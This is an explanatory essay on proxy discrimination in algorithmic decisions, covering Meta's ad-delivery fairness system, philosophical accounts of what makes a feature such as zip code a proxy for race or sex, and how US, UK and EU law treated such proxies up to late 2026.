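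This can go wrong on the invented platform that uses both sex and car pages. Suppose the summary contains only whether a user follows car pages. Even if the system stopped showing the mechanic's job to anyone who follows them, 60% of the remaining audience would be men, because the platform would still favour men among everyone else. The women who follow car pages, who had been the most likely women to see the ad, would no longer see it at all. Meta's summaries surely contain far more than one fact, so its system should do better.

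### How well the system works

The settlement set targets for Meta's housing ads. Among ads with at least 1,000 impressions, the variance had to be below 10% by sex for 91.7% of ads, and by estimated race for 81%. An outside reviewer checks compliance, but Meta pays the reviewer and supplies the totals, and the reviewer cannot inspect Meta's internal data.

Imana and colleagues ran their own test by placing the same ads with and without the system, which they switched on by declaring an ad to be about housing. With the system on, the variance by race fell from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 ads. The variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 ads, so there was less to correct.

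Imana and colleagues could not see the shares that Meta aims for, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads that used the system. This weakens the results because it made those ads likely to look close to the target. Still, the system clearly changed delivery. An ad for a hair product went to an audience that was 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% Black with it.

The change was much smaller when the same ad was declared as an employment or credit ad. Its audience was 55–60% Black, and the variance stayed above 10%. Meta has no legal duty to meet the housing targets for job ads. The test used only one ad and three audiences per category, so the evidence is modest, but it suggests the system does less for job seekers than for home seekers.

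Meeting the targets doesn't guarantee that more people see an opportunity. Because the variance counts impressions, not people, an ad that appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has no skew by this measure. In the experiments, the system reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, both groups in the comparison saw the ad less.

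Meta's system was still in place in mid-2026, when Corpus and Koenecke described it as handling ads that advertisers declare to be about housing, employment or credit. Imana and colleagues tested a simpler method, in which the advertiser splits its budget between separate campaigns for each group. It reached more people in every group, at a lower cost, than Meta's system did. But it uses the protected attribute openly, and advertising platforms do not let US advertisers target job ads by demographic group.

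## If use of the attribute does not settle it, what makes a feature a proxy?

An auditor with full access to a job-listing algorithm would know how well following car pages predicts a user's sex, how much it changes who sees an ad, and whether the algorithm also uses sex. The auditor might still not know whether following car pages is a proxy for sex, because they would have to decide which of these facts determine whether a feature is a proxy. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson calls this the *hard proxy problem* and distinguishes it from the practical problem of stopping models from relying on proxies.

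Proxies are hard to eliminate in practice, because a program without access to race or zip code can use other features in their place. Johnson, in *Algorithmic Bias*, argues that reducing a program's reliance on proxies also risks making its judgements less accurate, and concludes that there is no purely algorithmic solution.

Any solution also requires knowing which features to look for, and formal definitions can leave that open. Kilbertus and colleagues, for example, let people choose which features to label as proxies. The hard problem is deciding what should guide that choice.

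### Proxies and past discrimination

Johnson (2024), in *The Hard Proxy Problem*, asks what it means for an algorithm given only neutral-looking features to use them as proxies. She rejects two common answers, arguing that it is too strict to require that someone intended the discrimination and too lax to require only a correlation.

The paper's subtitle, "Proxies aren't intentional, they're intentional", uses the word in two senses. In everyday English, "intentional" means deliberate, but philosophers also use it to mean *about* something, as a map is about a city. Johnson claims that a feature can be a proxy without anyone using it deliberately, but that it must be about the protected group.

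It is not obvious how a zip code could be about race. An earlier version of the theory, which York University's news site YFile summarised in 2021, draws on *anti-individualism*, the view that what something represents depends partly on the world around it. A photograph of one identical twin looks just as much like the other, but it shows the twin who stood in front of the camera, because its history determines whom it shows.

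According to the finished article, which Hellman quotes, a feature is a proxy for a group when using the feature picks out the people it does because of a causal chain "initiated by acts of discrimination" against that group.

Suppose two cities both match the invented loan population. In the first, landlords and banks kept group 1 out of zip code A for decades. In the second, group 1 arrived by sea and settled near the harbour in B, and nobody kept them out of A. A blind lender's model gives zip code the same weight, 0.076, in both cities. On Johnson's account, zip code is a proxy for group membership in the first city but not in the second. An auditor would need to know the local history to tell the cities apart, because no test of the model or its data could reveal the difference.

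The account handles the sickle-cell test well. The allele is common in some populations because it protects against malaria, which explains who tests positive. Discrimination is not part of that explanation, so under this account the test is not a proxy for race, however strongly the two are correlated.

The model also does not have to infer anyone's race. Johnson gives an example of how a program can be biased without containing a stereotype. The program predicts whether someone is good with computers by finding the people in its training data who are closest in age and taking a majority vote. If most of the older people in the data were bad with computers, the program will classify older people as bad with computers, even though no line of its code refers to them.

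Johnson treats a program that represents the protected attribute as a separate case, in which proxy discrimination becomes "regular, old, run-of-the-mill discrimination". Examples would be the lender whose code works out race from zip code and a language model that infers an applicant's race from a résumé and acts on it. Datta and colleagues make this kind of inference the test of proxy use, whereas Johnson holds that a feature can be a proxy without it.

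On Johnson's account, a proxy need not currently be correlated with the protected attribute. According to Hellman, Johnson calls the focus on correlation a "red herring". Suppose the first city integrates until both groups are equally common in each zip code, but B is still poor after banks refused to invest there for decades. A lender that turns away residents of B now turns away as many members of group 0 as of group 1. But the old discrimination still explains why living in B predicts default, so zip code may still be a proxy for group membership on this account.

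That verdict is hard to accept. Everyone in B has a complaint about the city's past, but belonging to group 1 no longer affects a person's chance of a loan. Tschantz seems right here to require at least some capacity. Hellman once proposed, and then criticised, a historical account that included this requirement. On that account, a feature is a proxy if it correlates with the protected attribute and past injustice explains the correlation.

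Neither version easily accounts for proxies that did not begin in injustice. In the hiring model that Lipton and colleagues trained to equalise hiring, hair length served only to stand in for sex. Women's longer hair is a custom, and tracing it to discrimination would be a stretch. A defender could start the chain with the training constraint, which made the model favour women, but then hair length would be a proxy because of the designers' choice rather than the history of hair.

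### A different question

Hellman sorts existing accounts into three kinds. Johnson's is *historical*. *Statistical* accounts, such as Prince and Schwarcz's, define a proxy by how its power to predict the outcome depends on its correlation with the protected attribute. On *intentional* accounts, a feature is a proxy only if someone chose it to select people by that attribute, which is roughly the position of US constitutional law.

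She tests them on two cases described earlier, the life insurer that charges members of a genetic-disease support group more and the bank that unintentionally redlines by using zip code.

| Account | Is the Facebook group a proxy for genetic risk? | Is zip code a proxy for race? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical (Prince and Schwarcz, as Hellman reads them) | Yes | No |
| Historical | No | Yes |
| Intentional | No | No |

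The historical account fails to count the Facebook group as a proxy because people with a genetic condition would probably seek each other out even in a society that had never mistreated them. The intentional account fails to count either feature as a proxy because nobody chose them for their link to the protected attribute.

Hellman does not think these verdicts can show which account is correct, because people use "proxy" in all three ways and she sees no criterion for choosing between them as descriptions of its meaning. She suggests asking instead when we should treat a feature as if it were the protected attribute, and calls such a feature a *normative proxy*.

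The word "discrimination" has a similar double use. A law that sets the driving age at 16 discriminates by age in the sense that it treats younger people differently, but few people would object to it as discrimination. Someone can agree that a feature is a proxy for sex in the descriptive sense but deny that it should face the same scrutiny as sex. Calling a feature a normative proxy means that anyone who uses it has to meet the high standard of justification that applies to the protected attribute. Some uses will meet that standard, so using a normative proxy is not necessarily wrong.

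What makes something a proxy also depends on the setting. Hellman imagines Sarah, a club member who cannot attend a meeting and signs a form that lets Paul vote on her behalf. Paul is her proxy because she chose him, no matter how often the two agree. If the club's president chose Paul instead, and Sarah had no say in how he voted, he could still count as her proxy under the rules. But he would not be her proxy in the sense that matters, because members are supposed to exercise their own autonomy when they vote.

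This helps answer the earlier argument that something can stand in only for what is absent. Hellman agrees that a proxy stands in for something in both settings. But a club has a good reason to let Paul vote for Sarah only when she is away, because otherwise she would in effect have two votes. That reason doesn't apply to a lender's model, which can count both race and zip code against the same applicant. The ordinary meaning of "proxy" therefore gives little support to the target-unused condition.

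Hellman mainly criticizes Johnson's method. Johnson wants to describe when a feature is "meaningfully about" a group, without saying how anyone should treat it. Yet she relies on cases that feel "morally dubious", assuming this feeling indicates a robust connection with the protected group. She admits that this heuristic is fallible but argues that our intuitions are strongest in these cases. Hellman answers that if we use moral intuitions to identify proxies, the theory may really be identifying which features we ought to treat like race or sex.

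Hellman allows that Johnson may have a reply. One reply is that moral unease can help us find proxies without being what makes them proxies, just as a doctor may use pain to find a fracture without thinking that a fracture is a kind of pain. Johnson's theory can also count a feature as a proxy when it causes no moral unease. Suppose a charity gives grants to people from districts where banks once refused to lend to black residents. On Johnson's account, the district would be a proxy for race because past discrimination explains whom the grants reach, but many people would find nothing dubious about the grants.

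The example is a weaker objection to Hellman's own proposal. Hellman would ask whether the charity should have to justify the grants as it would have to justify grants based on race, and people who approve of the grants can still disagree about that.

### Reasons and causes

Hellman thinks we have to define discrimination before we can say when zip code should be treated as race. She starts from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, which says that discriminating against someone means treating them worse than others *because* they have, or seem to have, a feature the others lack. The philosopher Lily Hu, whose work Hellman discusses, distinguishes two readings of "because".

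In Hellman's example, Jack must choose whether to hire Jane, who is white, or Jamal, who is black. Jack sincerely rejects race as a consideration, but without realising it he sees Jamal as less qualified because Jamal is black, and he hires Jane. On the *reasons* view, Jack did not discriminate by race, because he did not take race to count against Jamal. On the *causes* view he did, because Jamal's race caused Jack to rate him as less qualified.

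Machine-learned proxies are rare on the reasons view, because a model has no reasons of its own in this sense. A feature can be a proxy only if a person has told the system to find or use one. The blind lender's zip code isn't a proxy, and neither are the women's colleges that Amazon's software marked down, unless somebody at Amazon wanted the software to exclude women.

Few features remain proxies under the reasons view. One is the masked bank's test of whether a zip code is white or black, if the bank designed the test to keep black applicants from getting loans. Hair length in the constrained hiring model may be another, because the model's designers set out to weaken the link between its scores and sex. Meta's system for reducing skew in ad delivery is similar. Under this view, a system whose designers wanted to help a disadvantaged group could contain proxies even when an ordinary blind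 model that harms such a group contains none.

Hellman mentions that the view could be widened by arguing that some processes inside a model are enough like acting for a reason, but she leaves this open. The language models that Karvonen and Marks edited would be among the better candidates, since removing what looked like a representation of race removed most of the gap in interview rates. A lending model that consists of two numbers, one for each zip code, contains nothing that could function as a reason.

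The causes view allows far more features to count as proxies, excluding only those with no causal connection to the protected attribute. Race affects people's income, for example through discrimination by employers or worse schooling, and income affects a lender's prediction. Race is therefore a cause of the prediction, and income could be a proxy for race. Statistical, historical and intentional accounts are all compatible with this view.

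This is the broadest of the four senses of "use" described at the start, in which a model uses race if race affects its predictions by any route. Proxy discrimination does require use in this sense. But a blind lender that asks only about income meets the requirement, so the requirement doesn't support the stricter view that the model has to infer anyone's race.

Hellman takes the causes view, though her wording fits people better than models. She writes that A discriminates when A's *perception* of a trait causes A to treat someone differently. This describes Jack, who perceives Jamal's race, but not a lender's race-blind model, which perceives no one's race. For algorithms, Hellman relies on the looser idea that the trait itself helps to bring about the decision. That idea may be right, but it makes the first step much easier to pass, so the result depends mostly on the second.

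### Why race and sex are protected

The second step is to ask why the law and morality protect some traits and not others. A rule against people whose surnames begin with M would be arbitrary, but it would not raise the same concern as a rule against women. According to Hellman, this is because treating people differently by race or sex is more likely to express contempt for them. A feature is then a normative proxy if the protected attribute affects the decision through it and using the feature has a similar meaning.

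She applies this to three cases:

- Software marks down graduates of Wellesley and Smith, two women's colleges. People know Wellesley as a women's college, so excluding its graduates expresses much the same thing as excluding women. Attendance is a normative proxy for sex.
- The bank's unintentional redlining is a closer case, but zip code is plausibly a normative proxy for race, because people associate refusing loans by area with the history of redlining.
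- A university favours applicants whose parents did not graduate from college, in order to admit more Black and Latino students. The preference does not express what a racial preference would, so it is not a normative proxy, even though the university chose it for its link with race.

The second case seems close to Johnson's view, but Hellman's account depends on what people now know about the history. If everyone forgot about redlining, zip code would no longer count as a normative proxy for race on Hellman's account, but it still would on Johnson's.

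Hellman says she is illustrating her view of why traits are protected, not defending it, and machine learning poses some difficulty for that view. Yeom and colleagues found a combination of 58 variables in a model of violent crime that was closely associated with the racial make-up of a community. But people would see no message in a weighted sum of 58 variables, so it would presumably not be a normative proxy. The more obscure the combination a model finds, the less likely it would be to count as one, although the people it disadvantages are no better off.

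In 1997, the law professors Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole made an argument about negative attitudes. It implies that a lender that secretly uses zip code as an accurate stand-in for race avoids part of the wrong of openly classifying applicants by race.

The argument has two limits. First, the effect on attitudes is only part of the wrong. An applicant who is refused a loan because of a racial generalisation still loses the loan even if nobody knows the reason. Second, people may learn that lenders are using a neighbourhood as a proxy for race. Once they do, refusing loans there carries a message about race, as Hellman argues about redlining.

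Other explanations of why race is protected give different results. Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, draw on theories of racism as a feature of social structures and propose judging algorithms by their social impact. If race is protected because disadvantages accumulate on the same people, then a proxy that nobody understands can be as serious as one that everybody recognises. The 58-variable combination would then be a strong candidate for a proxy, at least if a city used the predictions in ways that made life worse in black communities. This account seems to fit machine learning better than one based on what a decision expresses, though it brings proxy discrimination close to disparate impact.

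### Could zip code be part of race?

Hu questions the assumption made so far, that race and zip code are two different things, one of which may stand in for the other. As Hellman reports the argument, we have to say what race is before we can say whether an algorithm discriminates by race or only by a "factor correlated with race."

Hu's own answer is "thick constructivist": race is made up of social facts, which might include where people can live, what work they can get and how officials treat them. When a model finds that being black goes with living in certain places, it has found part of "what being Black socially consists in", rather than a link between two separate things. On this view, a lender that penalises people for living in those places is using race.

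Gamal's *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* supports a similar conclusion with legal history. In 1920 a district court in Oregon ruled that Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India, could become a citizen. Federal law reserved naturalisation for white people and people of African birth or descent. On appeal, the circuit court asked the Supreme Court whether "a high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood", born in Amritsar, was white. The Supreme Court said no. In its question, the circuit court listed caste, ancestry, religion and birthplace as grounds for deciding Thind's race. Someone might now call all four proxies for race.

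Gamal uses this history to argue against statistical methods that are supposed to remove the effects of race from a model's inputs. These methods need a race variable that is separate from its proxies, but officials originally used those proxies to sort people into races.

In the loan example, 0.04 of the blind model's weight on zip code was the effect of zip code itself, and the rest came from its correlation with group membership. If living in B is part of belonging to group 1, the 0.04 is also partly an effect of group membership, and the averaged model, which keeps it, has not removed all of that effect. The calculation is still correct, but it gives the effect of the recorded group label rather than the effect of race.

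This view works less well for individuals than for groups. Hellman asks whether an employer that refuses to hire wheelchair users is acting on a proxy for disability or on disability itself. "Disability itself" is a natural answer, because using a wheelchair is one way of being disabled. Living in B, however, is not a way of belonging to group 1, since a fifth of B's residents belong to group 0. A constructivist can say that segregation helps define the groups without implying that each resident of B belongs to group 1. But then a lender that refuses a member of group 0 for living in B has not obviously refused them because of race.

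Hellman hopes to avoid most of this dispute. The employer has to meet the same standard of justification whether wheelchair use is a normative proxy for disability or a part of it, so nobody needs to settle which it is. She concedes that some features might be part of race without being normative proxies for it. Income could be one. A constructivist might well count economic position as part of race, but turning people down for low income does not express what turning them down for their race would. Almost every lender wants to know about income, so the dispute would come back in a very common case.

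### When the lender uses both

Johnson and Hellman both consider decisions based on neutral-looking features. Hellman asks about a feature used "alone or together with other neutral traits", which leaves out a lender that scores both race and zip code. Both accounts can be extended to such a lender without much difficulty.

| Account | What makes zip code a proxy for race | If the lender also uses race |
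|---|---|---|
| Johnson's | Past discrimination explains whom it picks out | Still a proxy; the use of race is ordinary discrimination |
| Intentional, with the reasons view | The lender chose it in order to select by race | A proxy if the lender chose zip code for that reason |
| Hellman's own | Race affects decisions through it, and using it has a similar meaning | Still a proxy if it was one before |
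| Hu's | Zip code may be part of race, in which case it is not a separate proxy | The lender uses race twice |

For Johnson, adding race to the model does not change how people came to live where they do. It can change the weight on zip code, but even the averaged model gives zip code a weight of 0.04. If people in B default more often because banks avoided group 1's neighbourhoods, that weight also results from discrimination. Zip code would then remain a proxy even in a model that gave it no borrowed weight.

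On the reasons view, whether a feature is a proxy depends on why the lender uses it. Suppose two lenders have identical models that openly score both race and zip code. Zip code is a proxy for race if the lender added it to infer the race of applicants who leave the race question blank, but not if the lender added it because flood damage in some areas makes people default.

On Hellman's account, using race could matter because of the message it sends. A lender's use of zip code may look innocent until people learn that the lender also marks applicants down for being black. The penalty for living in a black neighbourhood would then be more likely to express contempt. Using race openly would therefore strengthen the case for calling zip code a proxy, which is the reverse of the target-unused condition.

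Hu's argument raises a different kind of problem for that condition. If zip code is part of race, then a model that uses zip code also uses race, whatever columns the lender deletes. Features that merely correlate with race, such as a taste for some brand of shoes, could still meet the condition. But zip code would not, and it is the example most people have in mind when they talk about proxies for race.

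## How does the answer change what the law treats as discrimination?

If the law treats zip code like race, a lender that penalises people for living in zip code B can rarely defend itself by showing that its model is accurate. If the law treats zip code as a neutral feature with unequal effects, the lender can try to justify using it, though some American rules no longer require a justification. To decide between these treatments, American courts mostly look at why someone chose the feature, while European courts also look at how closely it matches the protected attribute.

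### "Because of" or "in spite of"

The leading American case on reasons is *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts put veterans ahead of everyone else for civil service jobs, and more than 98% of its veterans were men. Helen Feeney was not a veteran, so male veterans with lower exam scores ranked above her. The US Supreme Court upheld the law. Legislators must have known it would mostly help men, but the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids only a choice made "because of" the harm to a group, not "in spite of" it.

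*Feeney* concerned a government, but courts require similar intent to find a private firm liable for disparate treatment. This protects the blind lender in the loan example. Its model gives zip code a weight of 0.076, of which 0.036 comes from its correlation with group membership. In a statistical sense, the model does use zip code partly because it tracks the group, but nobody at the lender chose zip code to harm group 1. Even if the lender found out about the 0.036 and kept the model for its accuracy, it would be acting in spite of the harm.

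The Justice Department took a similar approach in July 2025, in the Attorney General's memorandum to federal agencies on discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The memorandum treats a neutral criterion as an unlawful proxy if an organisation intentionally uses it as a substitute for openly considering race or sex. One example is recruiting in certain areas mainly because of their racial composition. The memorandum doesn't say that the protected attribute must be absent for a criterion to count as a proxy, though the word "substitute" recalls that view. Such a condition would add little, because an organisation that openly used race would usually face legal trouble anyway.

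Most of the memorandum's examples are practices meant to help minority groups. The university in Hellman's example favours applicants whose parents did not graduate, because it wants to admit more Black and Latino students. Under the memorandum's approach, the university uses an unlawful proxy, but the blind lender does not, even though it charges group 1 more. Under Hellman's own account, the university does not use an unlawful proxy.

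The memorandum is guidance and does not bind courts, which have sometimes been more lenient. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld a race-neutral admissions policy at a selective Virginia high school, although board members had wanted the school to admit more Black and Hispanic students. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

In 2019, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed a test based on a model's input features. The proposal would have given landlords and lenders a defence, or *safe harbour*, when someone challenged a model's unequal effects. One way to qualify was to show that the model predicted something legitimate, such as credit risk, and that its inputs did not rely in any material part on "substitutes or close proxies" for protected classes.

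The proposal did not define "close", so it is unclear whether zip code would be close enough in the loan example, where it reveals an applicant's group with 80% accuracy. The test also applied to one factor at a time, so it could miss proxies that combine several, such as the 58-variable combination that Yeom and colleagues found in a model of violent crime.

HUD replaced this defence in its September 2020 final rule with a different one for predictive practices. The rule never took effect because a federal court in Massachusetts suspended it first, according to a later HUD notice.

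### Credit and housing rules at the end of 2026

A lender's reasons matter more now because the federal government has been cutting back disparate-impact liability, which does not depend on those reasons. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. That December, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate-impact liability from its rules under Title VI, which prohibits discrimination by recipients of federal money.

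The largest change for lenders concerns the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, the Act's main regulation, and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Regulation B had referred to the test since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change. The Bureau reasoned that discrimination "on the basis of" race does not refer to an action's effects, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

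Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes that under federal credit law, a lender that adopts neutral criteria as proxies for protected characteristics still commits intentional disparate treatment. But someone must have adopted the criteria for that purpose, so the new rule doesn't cover unintentional proxy discrimination, which Prince and Schwarcz expected machine learning to make more common.

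The rule faces at least two lawsuits. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed one on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Even if the rule survives, courts may read the Act differently, because they don't have to accept the Bureau's interpretation.

Housing law is different because the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate-impact claims, so an agency can't abolish them by changing its regulations. HUD published rules for these claims in 2013, and HUD (2023) reinstated them after the failed 2020 rule. In January 2026, HUD proposed to repeal those rules and leave the standards to the courts, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026).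 The proposal still appeared to be pending in November.

A mortgage lender is subject to both Acts, while a car lender is subject only to the first. The same weight on zip code, with the same effect on group 1, may therefore need a justification in a mortgage model but not in a car-loan model.

State law can fill some of this gap. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that keep strict rules. Massachusetts reached the settlement with Earnest over colleges' default rates. According to Smith's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026), fourteen state attorneys general said in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields.

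### What state hiring laws call a proxy

California's rules on automated decisions in employment, which took effect in October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act", meaning the state's employment discrimination law. Close correlation is enough to meet this definition, regardless of whether the employer's system also uses the protected attribute, why the employer chose the feature, or whether the feature affects the result.

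The rules forbid an employer to use an automated system or selection criterion, including a proxy, that discriminates on a protected basis, and they preserve the usual defences. Under their definition, hair length could be a proxy for sex in Lipton and colleagues' invented hiring example, but the ordinary model would not discriminate through hair length, because it did not use it.

Illinois took a narrower approach in an amendment to its Human Rights Act, effective January 2026. Employers may not use artificial intelligence that has the effect of discriminating against protected classes, and they may not "use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes". The amendment does not define "proxy" or mention whether the system also uses the protected attribute.

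The missing definition matters for an employer that uses zip codes to estimate applicants' commute times. On a correlational reading, the employer breaks the law in any segregated city. On an intentional reading, it breaks the law only if it wanted the zip codes to reveal race. On the reading that Prince and Schwarcz suggest, the answer depends on whether the zip codes are useful partly because they correlate with race.

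Legislators are unlikely to have had the target-unused condition in mind, because an employer could then escape the ban on zip-code proxies by also giving its software the applicants' race. The first part of the amendment would probably still apply to that employer.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a case that job applicants filed in 2023 against a maker of hiring software, has not yet settled how American courts will treat such proxies. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software can screen out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in their employment history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday replied that its technology looks only at job qualifications and not at protected traits, but software that ignores protected traits can still use proxies for them. In November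 Workday asked the judge to bar applicants from suing as a class and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people with age claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the hearing is on 9 March 2027 and that Workday argues the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data in the case contain no ages.

### When a proxy counts as the attribute itself

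In UK and EU law, a neutral-looking criterion can amount to direct discrimination even if nobody meant to discriminate and the model never receives the protected attribute. Weerts and colleagues set out two requirements. The criterion must have an "inextricable link" with the protected attribute, which is a demanding form of capacity, and the model must use the criterion in a way that leads to less favourable treatment. If both are met, the user of the model generally can't justify the result.

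The classic British case is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). A council let people who had reached the state pension age swim for free. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James and his wife were both 61, so he had to pay and she did not. The council had meant to help pensioners, not to disadvantage men. The House of Lords still found direct discrimination, because he would have got in free but for his sex.

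UK courts now describe the link in such cases as *exact correspondence*. Everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected characteristic, but the criterion need not disadvantage everyone who has it. The pool's policy qualified even though it disadvantaged only men between 60 and 64.

This one-way test can give very different results from the two-way measure that Datta and colleagues use. On the two-way measure, attending one of the women's colleges that Amazon's software marked down has almost no association with sex. But the penalty fell only on women, so the correspondence is exact under the one-way test. The veterans' preference in *Feeney* would not meet the British test, because many men were not veterans and lost out too. In the UK, it could be indirect discrimination, and the state would have to justify it.

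The EU's Court of Justice has been less consistent:

| Case | Criterion | Protected attribute | Was it direct discrimination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dekker* (1990) | Pregnancy | Sex | Yes |
| *Maruko* (2008) | Marriage, where same-sex couples could not marry | Sexual orientation | Yes, if the national court found the couples' situations comparable |
| *Jyske Finans* (2017) | Country of birth | Ethnic origin | No |
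| *WABE* (2021) | Wearing any visible religious, political or philosophical sign at work | Religion or belief | No |
| *WABE* (2021) | Wearing a large, conspicuous sign of this kind | Religion or belief | It could be |

In *Jyske Finans*, a case especially relevant to lending, a Danish finance company asked a borrower for extra identification because he was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The Court held that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin, since a country can contain people of many ethnic origins. Similarly, living in a zip code where a fifth of the residents belong to group 0 does not seem to establish by itself that a person belongs to group 0.

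The ruling on conspicuous signs is broader than the British test, because someone might wear a large political badge. Weerts and colleagues therefore suggest a different common factor, which is that the courts require a *deterministic* link for direct discrimination. This means that the person would not have met the criterion but for the protected attribute. For example, a pregnant woman would not be pregnant if she were not a woman. A feature with only a statistical link to the protected attribute falls under indirect discrimination.

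They acknowledge that no court has spelled this out, and that "but for" reasoning does not explain every decision. Such reasoning is also harder to apply to groups than to individuals. In the loan population, 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 live in B. If group membership alone explains the difference, at least three-quarters of group 1 members in B would not live there but for their group. That is strong evidence about the group as a whole, but it doesn't show which residents would have lived elsewhere.

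A protected attribute may be linked to a combination of features rather than to a single one. Weerts and colleagues imagine a school that was once only for boys and later admitted girls. Former pupils above a certain age are all male, so attendance and age together reveal a person's sex, even though attendance alone doesn't. They expect courts to consider some such combinations, though it is unclear how complicated these can be.

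An overall measure of association can also be low even when some categories are almost perfectly linked to a protected attribute. In the Adult data, relationship status has a mutual information of only 0.271 with sex, yet the category "husband" contains 19,715 men and one woman, and "wife" contains 2,328 women and three men. A penalty for being a wife would almost certainly be linked closely enough to sex. All 23 people born in Laos are in the category "Asian-Pac-Islander", but Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would accept that link. The sample is tiny, and being born in Laos does not follow from belonging to that category.

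The criterion must then have significantly influenced the decision, though it need not have been the main cause. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a woman dismissed for stealing from a bag in the women's changing room at work. She could not have committed the theft without access to the room, but her access was only part of the background to her dismissal.

This approach does not depend on whether a model also takes the protected attribute as an input. The colleges would have indicated an applicant's sex just as well if Amazon's software had also been given sex as an input. Adding sex could have mattered only by changing how much the colleges influenced the score.

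A feature that isn't inextricably linked to a protected attribute can still lead to direct discrimination if someone uses it for a discriminatory reason. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters about six metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district but at a reachable height elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice held that the complainant, a shopkeeper who was not Roma, could bring the claim, and that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted or kept it for reasons connected with the ethnic origin of most residents.

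On Hu's view of race, a member of group 0 who lives in B may not seem to have been refused a loan because of race. Under *CHEZ*, they may still have a claim if the lender avoided B because of who mostly lived there. But such a claim depends on the decision-maker's reasons, conscious or not, and Weerts and colleagues leave open how this would apply to a model. Claims about a model's effects are easier to bring, and the Dutch and French bodies that ruled on Meta's job ads both found indirect discrimination.

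### Is it lawful to use T to remove a proxy effect?

The averaged model removes the weight zip code gains as a proxy for the protected attribute, T, but a lender can build it only by first fitting a model that includes T. In the United States, this may lead to a charge of disparate treatment. Regulation B prohibits creditors from considering race or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction" unless another law permits or requires it. It also generally prohibits them from asking applicants about either, except for mortgages, where lenders must collect this information.

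The best argument for allowing the protected attribute in training is that an applicant's own group does not affect their result. Yang and Dobbie argue that using race to remove its influence serves the aims of equal protection better than excluding race from the model, because race still influences a blind model's predictions through other features.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* gives this argument some support. The Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for throwing out promotion exam results because of the candidates' race. But it also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. A lender that fits an averaged model before it scores any applicants is in a similar position, though *Ricci* concerned an employment exam, not a statistical adjustment.

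One objection is that the adjustment makes some people worse off. Moving from the blind model to the averaged one raises the predicted risk in A from 0.092 to 0.11, and most people in A belong to group 0. They could complain that the lender used data about race to raise their interest rates, and did so "because of" the effect on the groups, not in spite of it.

The lender could reply that the blind prediction for A was low partly because living in A suggests that someone belongs to group 0. The averaged model removes that discount of 0.018 and adds no penalty. This reply is persuasive if the averaged prediction is the right baseline, but a court might start from the blind model instead, particularly if the lender has already used it.

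Another objection is that using T in training can also do harm, as it did in the hiring model that learned to favour long hair. A rule that allowed any use of T before prediction would allow that model. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids American employers to use different cut-off scores for men and women on employment tests, even though separate cut-offs were the less harmful remedy in the hiring example.

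A better legal test would be how T is used during training. Fitting a model with T so that the other features keep only their own predictive power is easier to defend than training a model to find features that can replace T. A lender would have to show which it had done, and regulators would need the expertise to check, which was one of Prince and Schwarcz's concerns.

In September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block a New Jersey rule, adopted in December 2025, that covers disparate impact in lending. The association argues that the surest way to comply is to make race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). No judge had ruled on this at the time. The argument is strongest against treating applicants of different races differently. It is weaker against a model that uses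 race only to keep other features from acting as proxies for it, although the association might object to that too.

European discrimination law seems to be less of an obstacle. Direct discrimination requires less favourable treatment, and the averaged model treats two people in the same zip code alike, whatever their group. There is a precedent in insurance. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums, even though sex helps predict claims. The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling still let insurers collect data on sex for internal risk assessment.

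Those guidelines also let insurers use factors that correlate with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right". For car insurance, insurers can use engine size but not a driver's height or weight. This test is close to the idea of borrowed weight, but a true risk factor can still borrow some of its weight, as zip code does in the loan example.

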